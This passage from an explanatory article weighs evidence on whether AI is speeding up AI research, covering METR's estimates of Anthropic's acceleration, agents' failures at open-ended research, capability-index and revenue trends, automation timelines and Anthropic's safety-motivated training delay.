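The 15% does not measure AI's share of progress, because an AI system that rarely has good ideas could still contribute a great deal if it were cheap to run many times and someone picked out its best attempts. Overstated write-ups are a problem because they make those attempts harder to recognise.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors judged the results and rejected both.

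Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. Still, they knew the questions well, and the test covers open-ended research. As *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, benchmarks of AI research mostly use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify.

Newer models have improved most on such tasks. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work that is easy to check, partly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In the larger assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such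 contributions might come soon.

These failures are consistent with the evidence of a large speed-up, because researchers can give AI the parts of a project it does well and do the rest themselves. A lab can therefore move much faster with AI that would fail if left alone for a week. The failures suggest that the remaining human work is largely choosing questions and judging answers. If those tasks are hard to automate, the late surge in speed that Amdahl's law predicts will be slow to arrive.

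### Has the overall curve bent?

If AI were speeding up the whole field, the best models' scores should be rising faster than before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above that trend. It beat the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by five points, or a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days.

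Two models above a trend line could mean that progress has sped up, or that it jumped once and will continue at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Adding unreleased models makes a single jump less plausible and has raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But it could exaggerate the change if analysts date new models by when Anthropic finished them and old ones by when it released them.

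METR compares periods of 19 and 12 months, which are similar enough in length that the comparison largely avoids the bias that makes change over short intervals look fast. The choice of starting point could distort it more. METR notes that the true acceleration could be lower if the earlier period was unusually slow.

A temporary jump in compute could also look like an acceleration. If a developer that normally triples its training compute each year increases it ninefold in a single year, the part of its progress that comes from compute doubles that year, even if no researcher works faster, and then falls back. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The industry's supply of chips has not been growing faster either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold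 a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

Spending can also be misleading, because the total can speed up even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

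Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The best score on a capabilities index could also start rising faster if a developer that had been improving faster all along caught up with the leader. More revenue also pays for more compute, which speeds up progress even if AI contributes nothing to the research itself.

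People can also produce a jump in progress. Claude Mythos Preview was far above the earlier trend in spring 2026. Anthropic asked the staff behind it how they had achieved this, and confidently attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, and AI probably explains much of the current pace, but the acceleration began partly for other reasons. The evidence for the rest of the field is weaker.

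### When might AI do most of the research?

METR's estimate allows a rough projection for Anthropic. Suppose AI's share of the company's progress was 10% in October 2025, which is a guess, and 38% a year later. The ratio of AI's contribution to everything else then rose from 0.11 to 0.61, doubling about every five months. If that growth continued, the crossover would come in early 2027 and AI's share would reach 90% in the spring of 2028. Using the estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9, with the same starting point, moves the crossover to about the beginning of 2028. One year of data isn't enough to establish that the ratio will keep growing at a steady rate.

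Forecasts of full automation concern a later stage. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research its models do. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The figures cover only a few months and measure the share of work done by the models, which may be doing mostly the easier tasks. Cotra goes further, concluding from METR's result that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

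Another reason to expect automation soon is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) cites METR's measure of the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that AI increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too, so coding needs less human attention at every stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* projects that, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

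A success rate of 50% is still far too low for unattended research. A project that needs all ten of its tasks to succeed at that rate will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. AI can catch some of its own failures, but the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it is worst at this when no test gives a clear answer.

Leaders of AI companies have given dates too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Both have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, though they also know about models that the public hasn't seen. In autumn 2026, FutureSearch estimated a 31% chance that Google would report by the end of 2027 that it had crossed one of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Google listed both as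 not reached when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The forecast is about what Google will announce, and Anthropic's dispute over a factor of two shows how far an announcement can lag behind the evidence.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast includes physical work, and the survey predates most of the progress in coding agents. Experts at the July 2025 workshop on automating AI research had expectations ranging from rapid acceleration to an early plateau.

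Recent forecasting errors have been on the cautious side. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that people surprised by METR's result should ask why they were. He also puts the doubling several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid automation. But the comparison depends on METR's central estimate, and 1.3 is still within the range that METR wouldn't find surprising.

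*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also concerns what is technically possible, and people still decide when a company trains its models and what it uses them for.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later. At that rate, the company's researchers would be without the newest model about a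 fifth of the time, though they could still use the previous one.

A delay in training does not necessarily delay progress by as much, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.
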